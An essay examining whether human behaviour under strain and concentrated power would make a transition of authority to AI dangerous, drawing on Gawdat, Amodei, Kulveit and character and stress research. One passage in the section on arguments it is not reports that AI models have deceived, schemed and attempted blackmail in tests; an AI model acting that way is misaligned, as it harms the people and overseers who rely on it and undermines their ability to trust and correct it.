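# Would human behaviour make a transition of power to AI dangerous?

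## The question and the argument, premise by premise

Companies and governments now hand a good deal of work and a growing number of decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most writing about the dangers concerns the systems themselves, which might pursue goals their makers never intended. Some writers worry instead about people. They expect the transition to put many people under strain and give a few enormous power, and they expect both groups to behave badly. Their bad-behaviour argument is that human conduct during the transition would cause serious harm even if the AI systems worked as intended. Opponents reply with the cooperation argument, which holds that people's capacity to cooperate, especially under pressure, makes the transition safer.

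The disagreement matters in practice because, if the pessimists are right, a company could build a perfectly reliable and obedient AI system, but the danger would remain and might even grow.

### What "transition of power to AI" can mean

A "transition of power to AI" covers the shift of work, decisions and possibly final authority from people to AI systems. One of these can shift without the others.

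Work moves when a machine does a job that somebody used to earn a living from. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that payment for labour has made up about 60% of US gross domestic product for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people have money to spend because their work is worth something to somebody, and the economy serves them because they have that money. If AI does the work, the money goes mainly to whoever owns the AI, and strikes lose their force because employers can use AI instead, so power moves from employees to owners as well as from people to machines.

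Decisions pass to AI when people keep their jobs but follow the system's recommendations. Kulveit and colleagues mention hiring, investing and choosing suppliers in firms, and drafting and interpreting laws in governments. They expect competition to drive the change, since a company that insists on close human oversight will lose ground to one that does not. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, said in an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025) that when the software managing Google's infrastructure called for another server somewhere, the staff supplied it and hardly ever checked. This kind of delegation takes power from the official who could bend a rule or refuse an order and gives it to whoever sets up the system.

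Final authority passes to an AI system when nobody can overrule it in practice. This could happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it, while parliaments still sit and vote. It could also happen through a hand-over, a deliberate decision to give AI systems final authority over important matters. Even a hand-over shifts power between people, at least for a time, because somebody writes the system's objectives and everybody else has to live with them. Gawdat's interviewer, Steven Bartlett, raised this point when he said that a Chinese AI leader and an American one might have different orders. Gawdat agreed that this would be the case at first.

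The bad-behaviour argument is strongest while people are handing work and decisions to AI, because they can still mistreat one another on a large scale. Once AI has final authority, human misconduct can do less harm, which is why Gawdat and some others would like the hand-over to come soon.

### Who makes the argument

Gawdat was chief business officer of Google X, the experimental arm of Google's parent company. In the same interview, recorded for the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in August 2025, he forecast a dystopia lasting 12 to 15 years. He said signs of it were already visible in 2024, with more to come in 2026 and a clear slip in 2027. He called it a "human-induced dystopia using AI". He said every technology magnifies some human ability, as a car turns a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour into 250 or more, and that at this point in history AI will magnify "the evil that men can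 do".

Gawdat expects power to concentrate and spread at the same time. A handful of companies and states will own the strongest AI, while small groups will get cheap and effective weapons, as the Houthi movement in Yemen has by sending $3,000 drones against ships and aircraft worth hundreds of millions. Those at the top, unsure where the next threat will come from, will respond with surveillance and forced compliance. He also expects machines to take most jobs in the meantime. Governments will pay the unemployed a basic income, but the owners of the machines will see the recipients as a cost and gradually reduce the payments. When Gawdat asked Bartlett to picture the United States with 30% unemployment, Bartlett said there would be unrest in the streets.

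In the transcript, Gawdat blames the people at the top, an economic system that rewards them for buying labour cheaply, and the lack of anyone who can hold them to account. He excuses even some of the people at the top. He thinks Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, who run Google and its AI laboratory, are good men with no choice, because a listed company has to keep advancing. He also thinks most people want to love their families and eat a good meal, and he guesses that 98% of the people he knows would never hit anyone in the face. When Bartlett suggested that greed and hunger for power are inherent in humans, Gawdat disagreed. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* makes him seem to condemn everybody, because it reported his forecast along with his phrase "our stupidities as humans".

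Gawdat's forecast is weak. He offers no calculation behind the 12 to 15 years, and he says in the same conversation that anyone who claims to predict the future is arrogant. He calls the dystopia inescapable but also says that people could prevent it, which, read charitably, means that they could but won't. ZDNet Korea's *전 구글 X 임원, 충격 경고…"AI, 도구 아니라 인간의 주인 될 것* reports that by January 2026 he was telling another interviewer that a small dystopia had already begun. With a start date this loose, it is hard to say what would show him to be wrong, so the mechanism he describes deserves more attention than his dates.

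Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a more careful witness. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is unclear whether its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it". He doubts the systems more than the people, because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and US policymakers have mostly failed to adopt even simple restraints, such as limits on chip exports. He adds that job losses and concentrated wealth may force society to deal with the other dangers of AI amid public anger, perhaps even civil unrest.

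Yet Amodei also thinks the odds are good. He writes at the end of the essay that the outcome depends on "our character and our determination as a species", and he believes that humanity tends to find strength when things are darkest. The essay is therefore a source for both arguments. His evidence for optimism is little more than the courage he has seen in his own career and some encouraging signs among researchers, companies and legislators. He is also an interested party, which he acknowledges when he lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse powerful AI and calls it awkward for someone in his position to say so.

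Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made a similar but narrower remark. In April 2026, after an attack on his home, he compared the struggle among AI developers to the ring of power in Tolkien's novels and said that it "makes people do crazy things", as PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reported. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* reports that he proposes sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

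### The four premises

None of these men sets the argument out in steps. It needs at least the following:

1. People are disposed to behave badly in certain conditions.
2. The transition of power to AI will bring those conditions.
3. The bad conduct will add up to serious harm, because societies will fail to absorb it.
4. Those who gain power from the transition will not restrain themselves.

Bad conduct here means violence, fraud, scapegoating, abuse of office, and lawful choices that a person can see will seriously harm others.

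Premise 1 is trivially true if it means that some people sometimes behave badly under strain. The argument needs enough people to behave badly enough, in conditions that the transition will actually produce. The premises describe two routes to harm. Premises 1 to 3 together describe harm by large numbers of people, in which those who are displaced and frightened turn on each other or on whoever they blame. Premise 4 describes harm by a few people, which could happen even if nearly everyone else behaves well. Gawdat's forecast is mainly about this second kind of harm. He already thinks ordinary people are decent, so showing that they are is not enough to answer him.

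The route through the many is weaker than it sounds, because a reader can find each premise likely and still think the three are unlikely to all be true. For example, if a reader gave premise 1 a probability of 70%, premise 2 the same if premise 1 holds, and premise 3 the same if both hold, the probability of all three would be about 34%.

### Which premises the cooperation argument denies

One version of the cooperation argument is that premise 1 is false because people under pressure mostly share, queue and rescue each other. On this view, the conditions that pessimists fear bring out the best in people at least as often as the worst.

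A different reply is to play down premise 2. In a blog post that Bartlett read to Gawdat, Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. But he also expects the world to grow rich so quickly that governments can afford policies they could never consider before, and he thinks people can adapt to almost anything. Gawdat accepted that the world would grow rich, but asked who would distribute the wealth.

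In the version that denies premise 3, some people will behave badly, but others will respond through courts, unions, elections or neighbourliness. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a theoretical basis for this. He objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and none pushes back, so societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He finds that implausible given the historical record. But he also thinks the largest disruptions may come from social reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, because people act on what they believe is coming, as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. Collective action could then either correct the course of the transition or cause the conflict, so his paper weakens premise 3 but strengthens premise 2.

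Gawdat himself also points to cooperation between states, in the treaties that limit nuclear weapons, which rest on shared fear, and in the physics laboratory CERN, which rests on shared gain. The historian Yuval Noah Harari sees the lack of trust between rivals as the weak point.

The cooperation argument applies much less to premise 4, because people's readiness to help one another does not restrain a ruler who no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues explain that states have depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers, and that this dependence pushed them towards public schooling and wider political rights. Governments that live off oil revenue depend on their citizens less and answer to them less. A state that taxes AI profits and polices its streets with machines could depend on its citizens and answer to them even less. Amodei makes the related point that autocracies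 today need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be.

Anyone who uses the cooperation argument to meet premise 4 has to show that ordinary people will keep some leverage, such as a vote that counts or the ability to refuse an order. They also have to account for the fact that cooperation can serve bad purposes as well as good ones, since a secret police force also needs a great deal of it.

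### Two arguments that it is not

People often confuse the bad-behaviour argument with the claim that AI systems will have bad goals. Amodei takes that claim seriously, and reports that AI models have deceived, schemed and attempted blackmail in tests. The bad-behaviour argument is about what would still go wrong if AI systems did not have bad goals. Preventing bad goals can even make bad human behaviour more dangerous, because a fully obedient drone army contains no soldier who might refuse to fire.

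The bad-behaviour argument concerns common motives and conduct that may be entirely legal, so it also differs from the claim that a few criminals will misuse AI. The standard case of criminal misuse is a disturbed loner or a terrorist who gets a model's help in making a virus. Amodei stresses that such a motive can be extremely rare and still be enough, since it only has to occur once. The countermeasures are narrow and technical, such as Anthropic's filters against weapons-related answers, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. These filters will not stop a manager from dismissing half a department or a minister from ignoring the people dismissed.

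Amodei sorts the risks of AI into five classes: the systems' own goals, destruction by rogue actors, seizure of power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of rapid change. The bad-behaviour argument draws on the last three.

Kulveit and colleagues argue for something closer to it, but their argument doesn't depend on misconduct. In their account, competition pushes decision-makers at every level to keep reducing human involvement little by little, and those who resist lose their place to those who don't. Decent people could lose control of the economy and the state this way without anyone doing anything that looks wrong. Gawdat's description of Pichai fits this account better than it fits Gawdat's own talk of evil.

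### What would count as evidence

Only some of these disputes are open to research now. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast drew about the risks of AI, and to find where opposing arguments first diverge. On jobs, 47.8% of those points of divergence were forecasts, 37.8% were claims about cause and effect, 7.5% were present facts and 6.7% were values. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for instance, both accept that AI will eliminate jobs. They differ on whether the gains will spread, whether the labour market will recover without policy, and what society owes to people who lose from a change that is good on average. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and the models had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated, although two human reviewers had no reservations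 about 196 of the 200 reasoning chains they checked. The sorting is still useful because research can narrow a causal dispute and time settles a forecast, while a clash of values calls for negotiation.

Premise 1 is a causal claim that researchers can test today. Evidence supports it if the same people behave worse once their conditions change, in experiments or in records that follow workers from before a layoff to after it, and counts against it if people in real emergencies mostly help. Economists measure willingness to help with the public-goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money back, though everyone would gain if everyone contributed. Part of the dispute is about moral character, a person's lasting dispositions to act well or badly across situations. Situationism is the view that circumstances explain moral conduct better than character does. If it is correct,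 anyone could behave badly under bad conditions, which is alarming, but governments can change conditions more easily than they can change people's characters.

Premise 2 is a forecast about displacement, meaning the loss of a job, or of the chance to get one, because a machine does the work. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, though he agreed in January 2026 that it was probably not displacing jobs yet. He expects this shock to be worse than earlier ones because AI improves quickly and affects finance, consulting and law at once, leaving displaced workers no neighbouring field to move into. Steady employment among the workers most exposed to AI would count against his forecast.

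However, employment figures alone will not settle premise 2. Amodei also thinks the economy could grow by 10 to 20% a year, in which case many people could lose their place in society while owning more than before. Relative deprivation and status loss would then matter more than poverty. Relative deprivation is the sense of having less than one is entitled to or than others have, whatever one's absolute level. Status loss is the sense that one's social standing has fallen, which can happen without a fall in income. Studies of hungry or destitute people may be a poor guide to either. If Jedlička is right that expectation alone can set off conflict, surveys of what people fear are also evidence.

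Premise 3 is the hardest to test, because the same number of bad acts can fade away in one society and spread in another. Cases in which harm in one area disabled the remedy in another would support it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop of this kind, in which companies use wealth to gain political influence and use that influence to gain more wealth. Large waves of job loss that left courts, elections and public order intact would count against it. Observers also have to identify who does the damage. In a crisis, officials sometimes fear that the public will turn violent and take harmful measures as a result, which is known as elite panic. A historian who looked only at the death toll might blame the crowd for deaths those measures caused. Finally, a decade of higher crime and a civil war are both harm, and where "serious" harm begins is a question of value on which people will disagree.

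The most telling evidence for premise 4 is what people do when they gain power and lose supervision, both of which experiments can vary. Outside the laboratory, one sign to look for is an accountability gap, where harm is done through an AI system and nobody can identify a particular person as responsible. People who expect such a gap have less reason to hold back. Evidence against the premise would have to come from people who could have abused their power without consequences for themselves and did not. Promises are weaker evidence. Amodei reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but he evidently does not rely on self-restraint, even in his own industry. He wants close public scrutiny of AI companies and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may have to help oversee autonomous weapons.

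## Is bad behaviour a matter of character or of circumstances?

According to Premise 1 of the bad-behaviour argument, people are disposed to behave badly in certain conditions. This could mean that many people have bad characters that a comfortable life hides, or that the wrong conditions make most people behave badly, whatever they were like before. Psychologists have collected evidence on the question since the 1920s. In the late 1990s a few philosophers used that evidence to argue that most people have neither good nor bad moral character in the traditional sense.

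### What it takes to have a character

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) divides the idea of a lasting character trait into two requirements, stability and consistency. A trait is stable if the person reliably shows it whenever the same kind of situation recurs. It is consistent if she also shows it across otherwise different situations that call for it, including ones that make it difficult. For example, a temperate woman's moderation is stable if she eats moderately at restaurants year after year, and consistent if she is also moderate at home, alone, among friends, and in drinking and sex. Philosophers call a trait "global" if it has both features and "local" if it holds only in one narrow kind of situation.

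In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), the philosopher John Doris argues that we can attribute a global trait to someone only if observers have seen her act accordingly across very different situations, including some that put real pressure on her to do otherwise. By this standard, Gawdat's guess that 98% of the people he knows would never hit anyone in the face is no evidence about their characters, since few of them can have had much reason to hit anyone.

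The main argument for situationism is that if most people had virtues or vices as global traits, careful observation would find most of them acting consistently across very different situations. Psychologists have looked for this consistency and have not found it, so situationists conclude that most people do not have such traits.

In *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology*, Gilbert Harman (1999) argues that everyday moral thinking commits the "fundamental attribution error" of overlooking people's circumstances and attributing what they do to their character. He holds that there is no evidence for character traits in the sense such thinking assumes, and that believing in them leads to much evil. In *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, Clarke replies that there are good reasons to doubt whether the error psychologists produce in the laboratory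 pervades everyday judgements of people.

Doris makes a weaker claim. He accepts that people have local traits and that a few may be truly virtuous, but he thinks differences in how people act owe more to their situations than to their dispositions. He also thinks the same person often has both kind and cruel dispositions. One of his examples is Wirths, a German doctor who secretly treated Jewish patients after the law forbade it and later became a war criminal at Auschwitz. Doris cites Robert Jay Lifton, who concluded that doctors at the camp could avoid taking part in atrocities without suffering for it.

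If Doris is right, trusting in decent people is unwise, but the transition would not expose a hidden mass of wicked people either. Premise 1 would then have to rest entirely on the conditions people face.

### The experiments behind situationism

The oldest evidence comes from *Studies in Deceit* (1928), in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat in a variety of settings. According to Darley and Batson's summary in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), someone who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in the next. This is the most direct test of character in the debate, because it followed the same individuals from one temptation to another.

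Darley and Batson ran their own experiment at Princeton Theological Seminary in December 1970. They asked students to prepare a short talk and sent them one at a time to record it in the building next door. Some had to speak about careers for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest walks past a man whom robbers have left half dead and a stranger stops to help him. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. The experimenters had arranged for a man to sit slumped in a doorway along the route, and he coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

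Of the 40 students, 16 offered some kind of help. The share was 63% among those with time to spare, 45% among those who had to go straight over, and 10% among those who thought they were late. Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man as they hurried past. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would help.

However, these percentages come from small groups: five students out of eight, ten out of 22, and one out of ten. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, but 53% of those with the parable helped, against 29% of the others, and a larger study might have found that the parable did matter. Hurry correlated with helping at −0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Hurry therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in helping, which is the square of the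 correlation. Most of the difference between students who helped and those who did not came from something else.

It is also doubtful whether the students who walked on behaved badly in the sense that premise 1 requires, since many told an interviewer that they had not realised at the time that the man might need help. Others looked anxious when they arrived. They had hurried because the experimenter was depending on them, and Darley and Batson blamed "conflict, rather than callousness" for their failure to stop.

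Two other studies of helping appear in most accounts of situationism. Isen and Levin (1972) left a dime in the coin slot of a public telephone for some callers but not others, then had a woman drop her papers nearby. Of the 16 people who found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with one of the 25 who found none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other researchers had trouble replicating this, although many studies have found that mood affects helping. In Latané and Rodin's study (1969), people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. About 70% of those who were alone tried to help, but only 7% did when a stranger beside them failed to react.

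Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s are much more disturbing, because they concern doing harm, not just failing to help. An Experimenter told each participant that the study was about learning and instructed him to give another man, the Learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The Learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, the Learner sat in another room, and at 270 volts he screamed in agony and demanded to be let out. Eighty percent of participants went at least that far, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

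Milgram also described the set-up to other people and asked them to predict the results. None thought they would go beyond 300 volts themselves, and they expected at most 1 or 2% of others to go to the end. Doris takes this as a warning that people who trust in their own decency walk into morally dangerous situations without noticing.

Darley and Batson, Isen and Levin, and Milgram each observed their participants only once, in one situation, which limits what their experiments can show about character. They found that changing the situation changes how many people behave well, but they could not find out whether the same individuals would behave well in other situations. Harman and Doris instead infer that most people's helpfulness cannot be compassion, because a truly compassionate person would not need to find a dime before she picked up somebody's papers. The inference is reasonable,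 but only Hartshorne and May's work tests consistency directly.

### What the critics answer

The statistical reply grants that single acts are hard to predict and says that single acts are the wrong thing to look at. One school test is a poor measure of a child's ability in mathematics, while the average of 30 tests is a good one. The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that the same holds for conduct. Suppose that the correlation between any two single occasions is *r*. The correlation between a person's average over *n* occasions and her average over another *n* occasions is then

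*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.2, which is low, and *n* is 25, the result is 0.86. So a person's behaviour can be highly predictable on average from month to month, even if it looks erratic from day to day.

Doris accepts that such trends exist but points out that Epstein himself called the prediction of a particular act in a particular situation "usually hopeless". Both points are right, and which matters more depends on the kind of decision. An official who uses an AI system to decide thousands of benefit claims will, on average, act as she usually does, so her record is worth checking. A president's record is a poor guide to whether he will obey a court when he has an automated police force at his disposal, because he must make that choice only once.

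Christian Miller holds instead that most people have mixed traits. These are global, but each combines good dispositions with bad ones, so they are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. Someone might be quite ready to relieve suffering but also strongly inclined to avoid embarrassment. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think that fear of embarrassment explains much of what happened in the classic experiments, and that people have little idea how strongly it moves them. On Miller's view, a stranger who sits still while a woman cries for help triggers a different part of a bystander's character rather than overriding it.

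Walter Mischel, whom many regard as the leader of situationism in psychology, came to a similar position. At a summer camp, he and his colleagues recorded how children reacted when other children teased or approached them and when adults warned them. Each child behaved differently from one situation to the next, but followed their own pattern. Some lashed out when teased and others did not. Mischel thought these "if… then…" patterns were the stable part of personality. If so, the way someone has used power over others before is the best guide to how they will use it again, and a much better one than their table manners or gifts to charity.

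Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, objects that the experiments test for isolated habits of acting in stereotyped ways, whereas character in the Aristotelian tradition includes how a person reasons about her situation. Conduct that looks erratic to an observer may make sense given her values. Milgram's participants, for example, might have had compassion but let loyalty outweigh it. Other defenders of virtue reply that Aristotle thought virtue was rare, so he would have expected most people to fail in these experiments. Both replies may save virtue as an ideal, but neither is very reassuring about a transition of power to AI, because a society cannot count on people to refuse harmful orders if most of them lack virtue or let loyalty outweigh compassion.

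The most useful objection is that laboratories are artificial. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) watched 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that at least one bystander stepped in to help in 90.9% of them. On average, 3.76 of about 16 people present intervened, so more than three-quarters of the bystanders did nothing. This is nearly enough to support the cooperation argument in a street, where one or two helpers can be enough, but the argument requires much more when everybody has to refuse, for example when a government can simply replace staff who object to carrying out an unjust order.

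### What the archives did to two famous studies

For decades the Stanford prison experiment was the standard evidence that power corrupts ordinary people. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young male volunteers to be guards or inmates in a mock prison in a university basement. By the second day, according to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, the guards had begun to torment the inmates. They stripped, hooded and chained them, and deprived them of food and sleep. Half of the inmates broke down, and Zimbardo ended the planned two-week experiment on day six. People usually concluded that being made a guard is enough to make someone cruel.

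The French researcher Thibault Le Texier went through the archive of the Stanford prison experiment and wrote a book about it, *Histoire d'un mensonge* ("Story of a Lie"). In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* describes what may be the most revealing item, an 18-minute tape of David Jaffe, who acted as the prison's warden, meeting with a reluctant guard called John Mark. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* concludes from such recordings that the experimenters used psychological tactics on the guards, who did not become cruel of their own accord just because they had been given the role. A guest post on Retraction Watch has since raised the question of whether a journal should retract the study.

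This matters for premise 4, which is about people who gain power. The prison experiment can no longer support the claim that unchecked power over others is enough to make a normal person abuse it. It fits the narrower claim that people will mistreat others when someone in charge urges them to and gives them a reason.

Researchers have reinterpreted Milgram's work along the same lines. *Questioning authority* (Haslam, Reicher and Birney, 2016) reviews the criticisms of it, some of which are serious. Gina Perry, for instance, argues that Milgram failed to report ways his staff steered participants towards obedience, and that he suppressed versions of the study in which participants disobeyed. Haslam and colleagues still think the basic effect is real, because later experiments with milder harms and the same step-by-step escalation produced similar results.

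Haslam and colleagues, though, reject Milgram's view that people hand over their judgement to whoever is in authority and stop thinking about what they are doing. When a participant hesitated, the Experimenter used a series of prompts that began with a polite request and ended with the order "You have no choice, you must continue". Participants were least likely to comply with that order, which should have worked best if they were simply obeying. In a later experiment, the most effective prompt was an appeal to what the experiment required. Haslam and colleagues call the participants "engaged followers" who went on because they identified with the scientist and believed in his cause. In the archive they found that many participants were pleased to have taken part once Milgram had explained the experiment's value to science.

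This theory also accounts for the versions in which fewer people went to the end. Participants were much less willing to continue when the Experimenter left the room, when the Learner sat beside them, or when the Learner was a friend or relative. When two authority figures gave contradictory instructions at 150 volts, participants stopped there or one step later.

Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, reports evidence that most of Milgram's participants did not think they were putting anyone in real danger. In interviews after the experiment, participants said they had trusted the Experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and relatively few mentioned commitment to him. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, say these interviews further support their theory. However,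 they have a stake in that theory, and people may well claim afterwards that they never believed in the danger, even if they did. If the interviews are accurate, 65% is too high an estimate of how many ordinary people would knowingly risk killing a stranger on request.

But this kind of trust is also dangerous. An engineer who believes a safety team has checked the system, or a civil servant who assumes the ministry's lawyers have approved it, is in much the same position as a participant who trusted the experimenter from Yale. Either could do harm without having a bad character or even a bad motive.

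### How honest people are when nobody checks

All these studies tempted or pressured people to behave badly, so they give a lopsided picture. Economists have since measured what people do when they could profit from dishonesty at little risk.

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested whether people would try to return lost wallets. Their assistants walked into banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries, handed a wallet to an employee at the counter, said they had found it in the street, and left. They did this 17,303 times. Each wallet was a transparent case with a key, a shopping list and business cards that gave the owner's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then waited to see which employees would write to the owner.

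Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. There, employees reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one. Security cameras and the presence of other people did not explain the pattern. A check on some of the wallets found that more than 98% of the money was returned. The reporting rate was 9.2 percentage points higher for wallets with a key than for those without one. A key is valuable only to its owner, so part of the motive was concern for the owner. Cohn and colleagues argue that the rest was people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves, and that keeping a wallet feels more like theft when it holds more money.

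The study has limits. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost wallet found honesty* points out that the person who handed in the wallet had just set an example of honesty. The recipients were also at work, where looking after lost property may have been part of the job, and nearly half of them still did nothing about a wallet with money in it. Each employee faced only one wallet, so the figures don't measure individual character.

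Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, and differences in wealth explained little of this. Cohn and colleagues found that honesty was associated with inclusive political institutions, education and moral norms that extend to strangers. These are circumstances, but they take generations to build and work partly by shaping character. Character and circumstances are therefore harder to separate over a lifetime than in a short laboratory experiment.

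Dice experiments test honesty without an employer or an owner. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and a higher number usually earns more money. Researchers can't identify individual liars, but they know that if everyone were honest, each number would come up about a sixth of the time and the average would be about 3.5. An average close to 6 would mean that nearly everyone lies as much as possible. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled data from 90 studies of private reporting and found that people lie little, contrary to what economists had assumed for decades. The stakes in these games are small, and the results don't show whether people stay as honest when an AI system does the reporting for them.

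The evidence suggests that people are bad at predicting one another. Milgram's respondents expected participants to resist pressure to harm someone, but most gave in. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict how often lost wallets would be reported in the United States. On average, they expected reporting to fall from 73% for a wallet with no money to 55% for one with $94.15, but more money actually made people more likely to report the wallet. A group of 279 leading economists did a little better but also failed to predict the increase. Confident statements about how people will behave in the transition, whether from Gawdat or from his opponents, therefore deserve little weight unless somebody has observed people in similar conditions.

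Premise 1 holds, with qualifications. Most people are fairly honest when left alone, even when honesty costs them money. Many of the same people would probably take part in something harmful if an institution they trusted asked them to, in small steps and for a good cause. These conditions are more typical of working in a company or a ministry than of being unemployed. The studies are therefore more relevant to the people who will carry out the transition than to those who will lose their jobs in it.

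### What each view predicts for a transition

If character explains most conduct, the outcome of a transition depends mainly on who holds power. A leader who treated people fairly when she had little power should continue to do so when AI gives her a great deal. Elections, background checks and the removal of bad individuals would be the best protection, and the same rules would produce very different results under different leaders. But voters and boards would still have little evidence about whom to choose. Doris's test requires observers to have seen a person resist strong pressure in many kinds of situation, and nobody has yet been observed with the degree of power that Amodei describes.

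If circumstances explain most conduct, replacing the leader changes little, because the successor will face the same pressures and do much the same. How people design the transition then matters more, and the experiments suggest what to look for. Being in a hurry led seminary students to walk past a man in trouble, so a race between companies or states is dangerous even if everyone in it means well. Milgram's participants stopped when two authorities disagreed, which is a reason to require the consent of more than one body before an AI system may do something drastic. They were also less willing to hurt someone who sat beside them, and AI usually puts more distance between the person who decides and the person who suffers.

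Doris suggests that a married person who wants to stay faithful should turn down a flirtatious colleague's invitation to a candlelit dinner, rather than go and rely on willpower after the wine. Similarly, a government would do better to bind itself before it has the power it might abuse. Doris admits that avoiding temptation in advance isn't guaranteed to work, since people often fail to recognise a dangerous situation when they are in one.

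Amodei hopes that people who carry out orders will refuse the most inhumane ones. If Haslam and colleagues' theory of engaged followers is right, refusal depends less on how harsh the order is than on whether people believe in the cause. A government that can persuade its staff that they are saving the country would then be less likely to face refusals.

Circumstances are unlikely to explain everything, however. About a third of Milgram's participants refused to go to the end, although they were in the same situation as those who continued. Darley and Batson also found that personality did affect *how* the 16 helpers helped. Students with strongly orthodox beliefs tended to press their help on the man whatever he said, while those who saw religion as a search paid more attention to what he wanted. Sixteen people are too few to prove much, but Darley and Batson's explanation is plausible.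 They suggest that people decide whether to stop in a moment, so the situation tends to control that decision, while helping takes longer and leaves more room for personality. A decision to give AI systems final authority would take months or years, so the character of the people making it could matter more than it did in the decision to stop. Those people would also be designing the circumstances in which everyone else has to act.

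## How people behave under stress, in scarcity and in disasters

Whether hardship makes people behave worse depends on the kind of hardship. Results differ a good deal between studies of acute stress, lasting scarcity and disasters. Pessimists about the transition expect it to leave many people frightened, short of money and unsure whether anyone will help them, and they assume this will make people behave worse. The experiments on character mostly tested milder conditions, putting comfortable people in an awkward position for an hour or less.

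### Acute stress

Physiologists traditionally describe the response to danger as "fight or flight". In 2000, the psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues proposed another pattern, "tend and befriend", in which people under threat look after others and seek allies. They thought it applied mainly to women. *The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity* (von Dawans, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2012) tested whether men do it too by comparing 34 male students in Zurich who were put under stress with 33 who were not.

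The stressed students spoke in public for 12 minutes and later did mental arithmetic for eight, in a set-up designed to make them feel judged. The other students read aloud together in low voices and did easy counting. After each task, all of them played games for real money with strangers who had done neither task. In the trust game, a player could settle for 14 units each or trust his partner, who could then split a larger sum, such as 60 units, equally or keep it all. In the sharing game, he could keep 30 units or split them. In the punishment game, he could reject an unfair offer, such as 2 units for him and 48 for his partner, which left both with nothing.

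The stressed men trusted more, repaid trust more and shared more than the others, each by about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. They did not punish unfair offers more often. They took no more risks when they gambled alone, so general recklessness does not explain their trust.

Other laboratories have not reliably found the same. *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?* (Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm, 2022) pooled 23 studies with 2,197 participants. On average, stress lowered generosity and similar behaviour by 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and Nitschke and colleagues concluded that their question currently has no clear answer. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* (Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2021) tested 192 volunteers, more than earlier studies had, and found no significant effect on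 altruism, cooperativeness or nastiness. Von Dawans and her colleagues also got a different result when they tried again. In *Acute social and physical stress interact to influence social behavior* (2018), social stress or cold water alone made people somewhat less generous and trusting, but the two together brought them back to normal, which no simple theory of stress predicts.

An average near zero can mean that stress does nothing, or that it pushes people in different directions. There is some evidence for the second. *Empathy Modulates the Effect of Stress Reactivity on Generous Giving* (Azulay, Guy and colleagues, 2022) found that people with a lot of empathy gave more as their stress hormones rose, while people with little empathy gave less. If that result holds up, stress exaggerates existing differences in character.

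The kind of help also matters. In most of these experiments, people can be generous by ticking a box, but helping a neighbour through a bad year takes work. In *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, Forbes and colleagues (2024) let men choose whether to make a physical effort to earn money for themselves or for somebody else. When little effort was required, the stressed men favoured themselves more than the unstressed men did.

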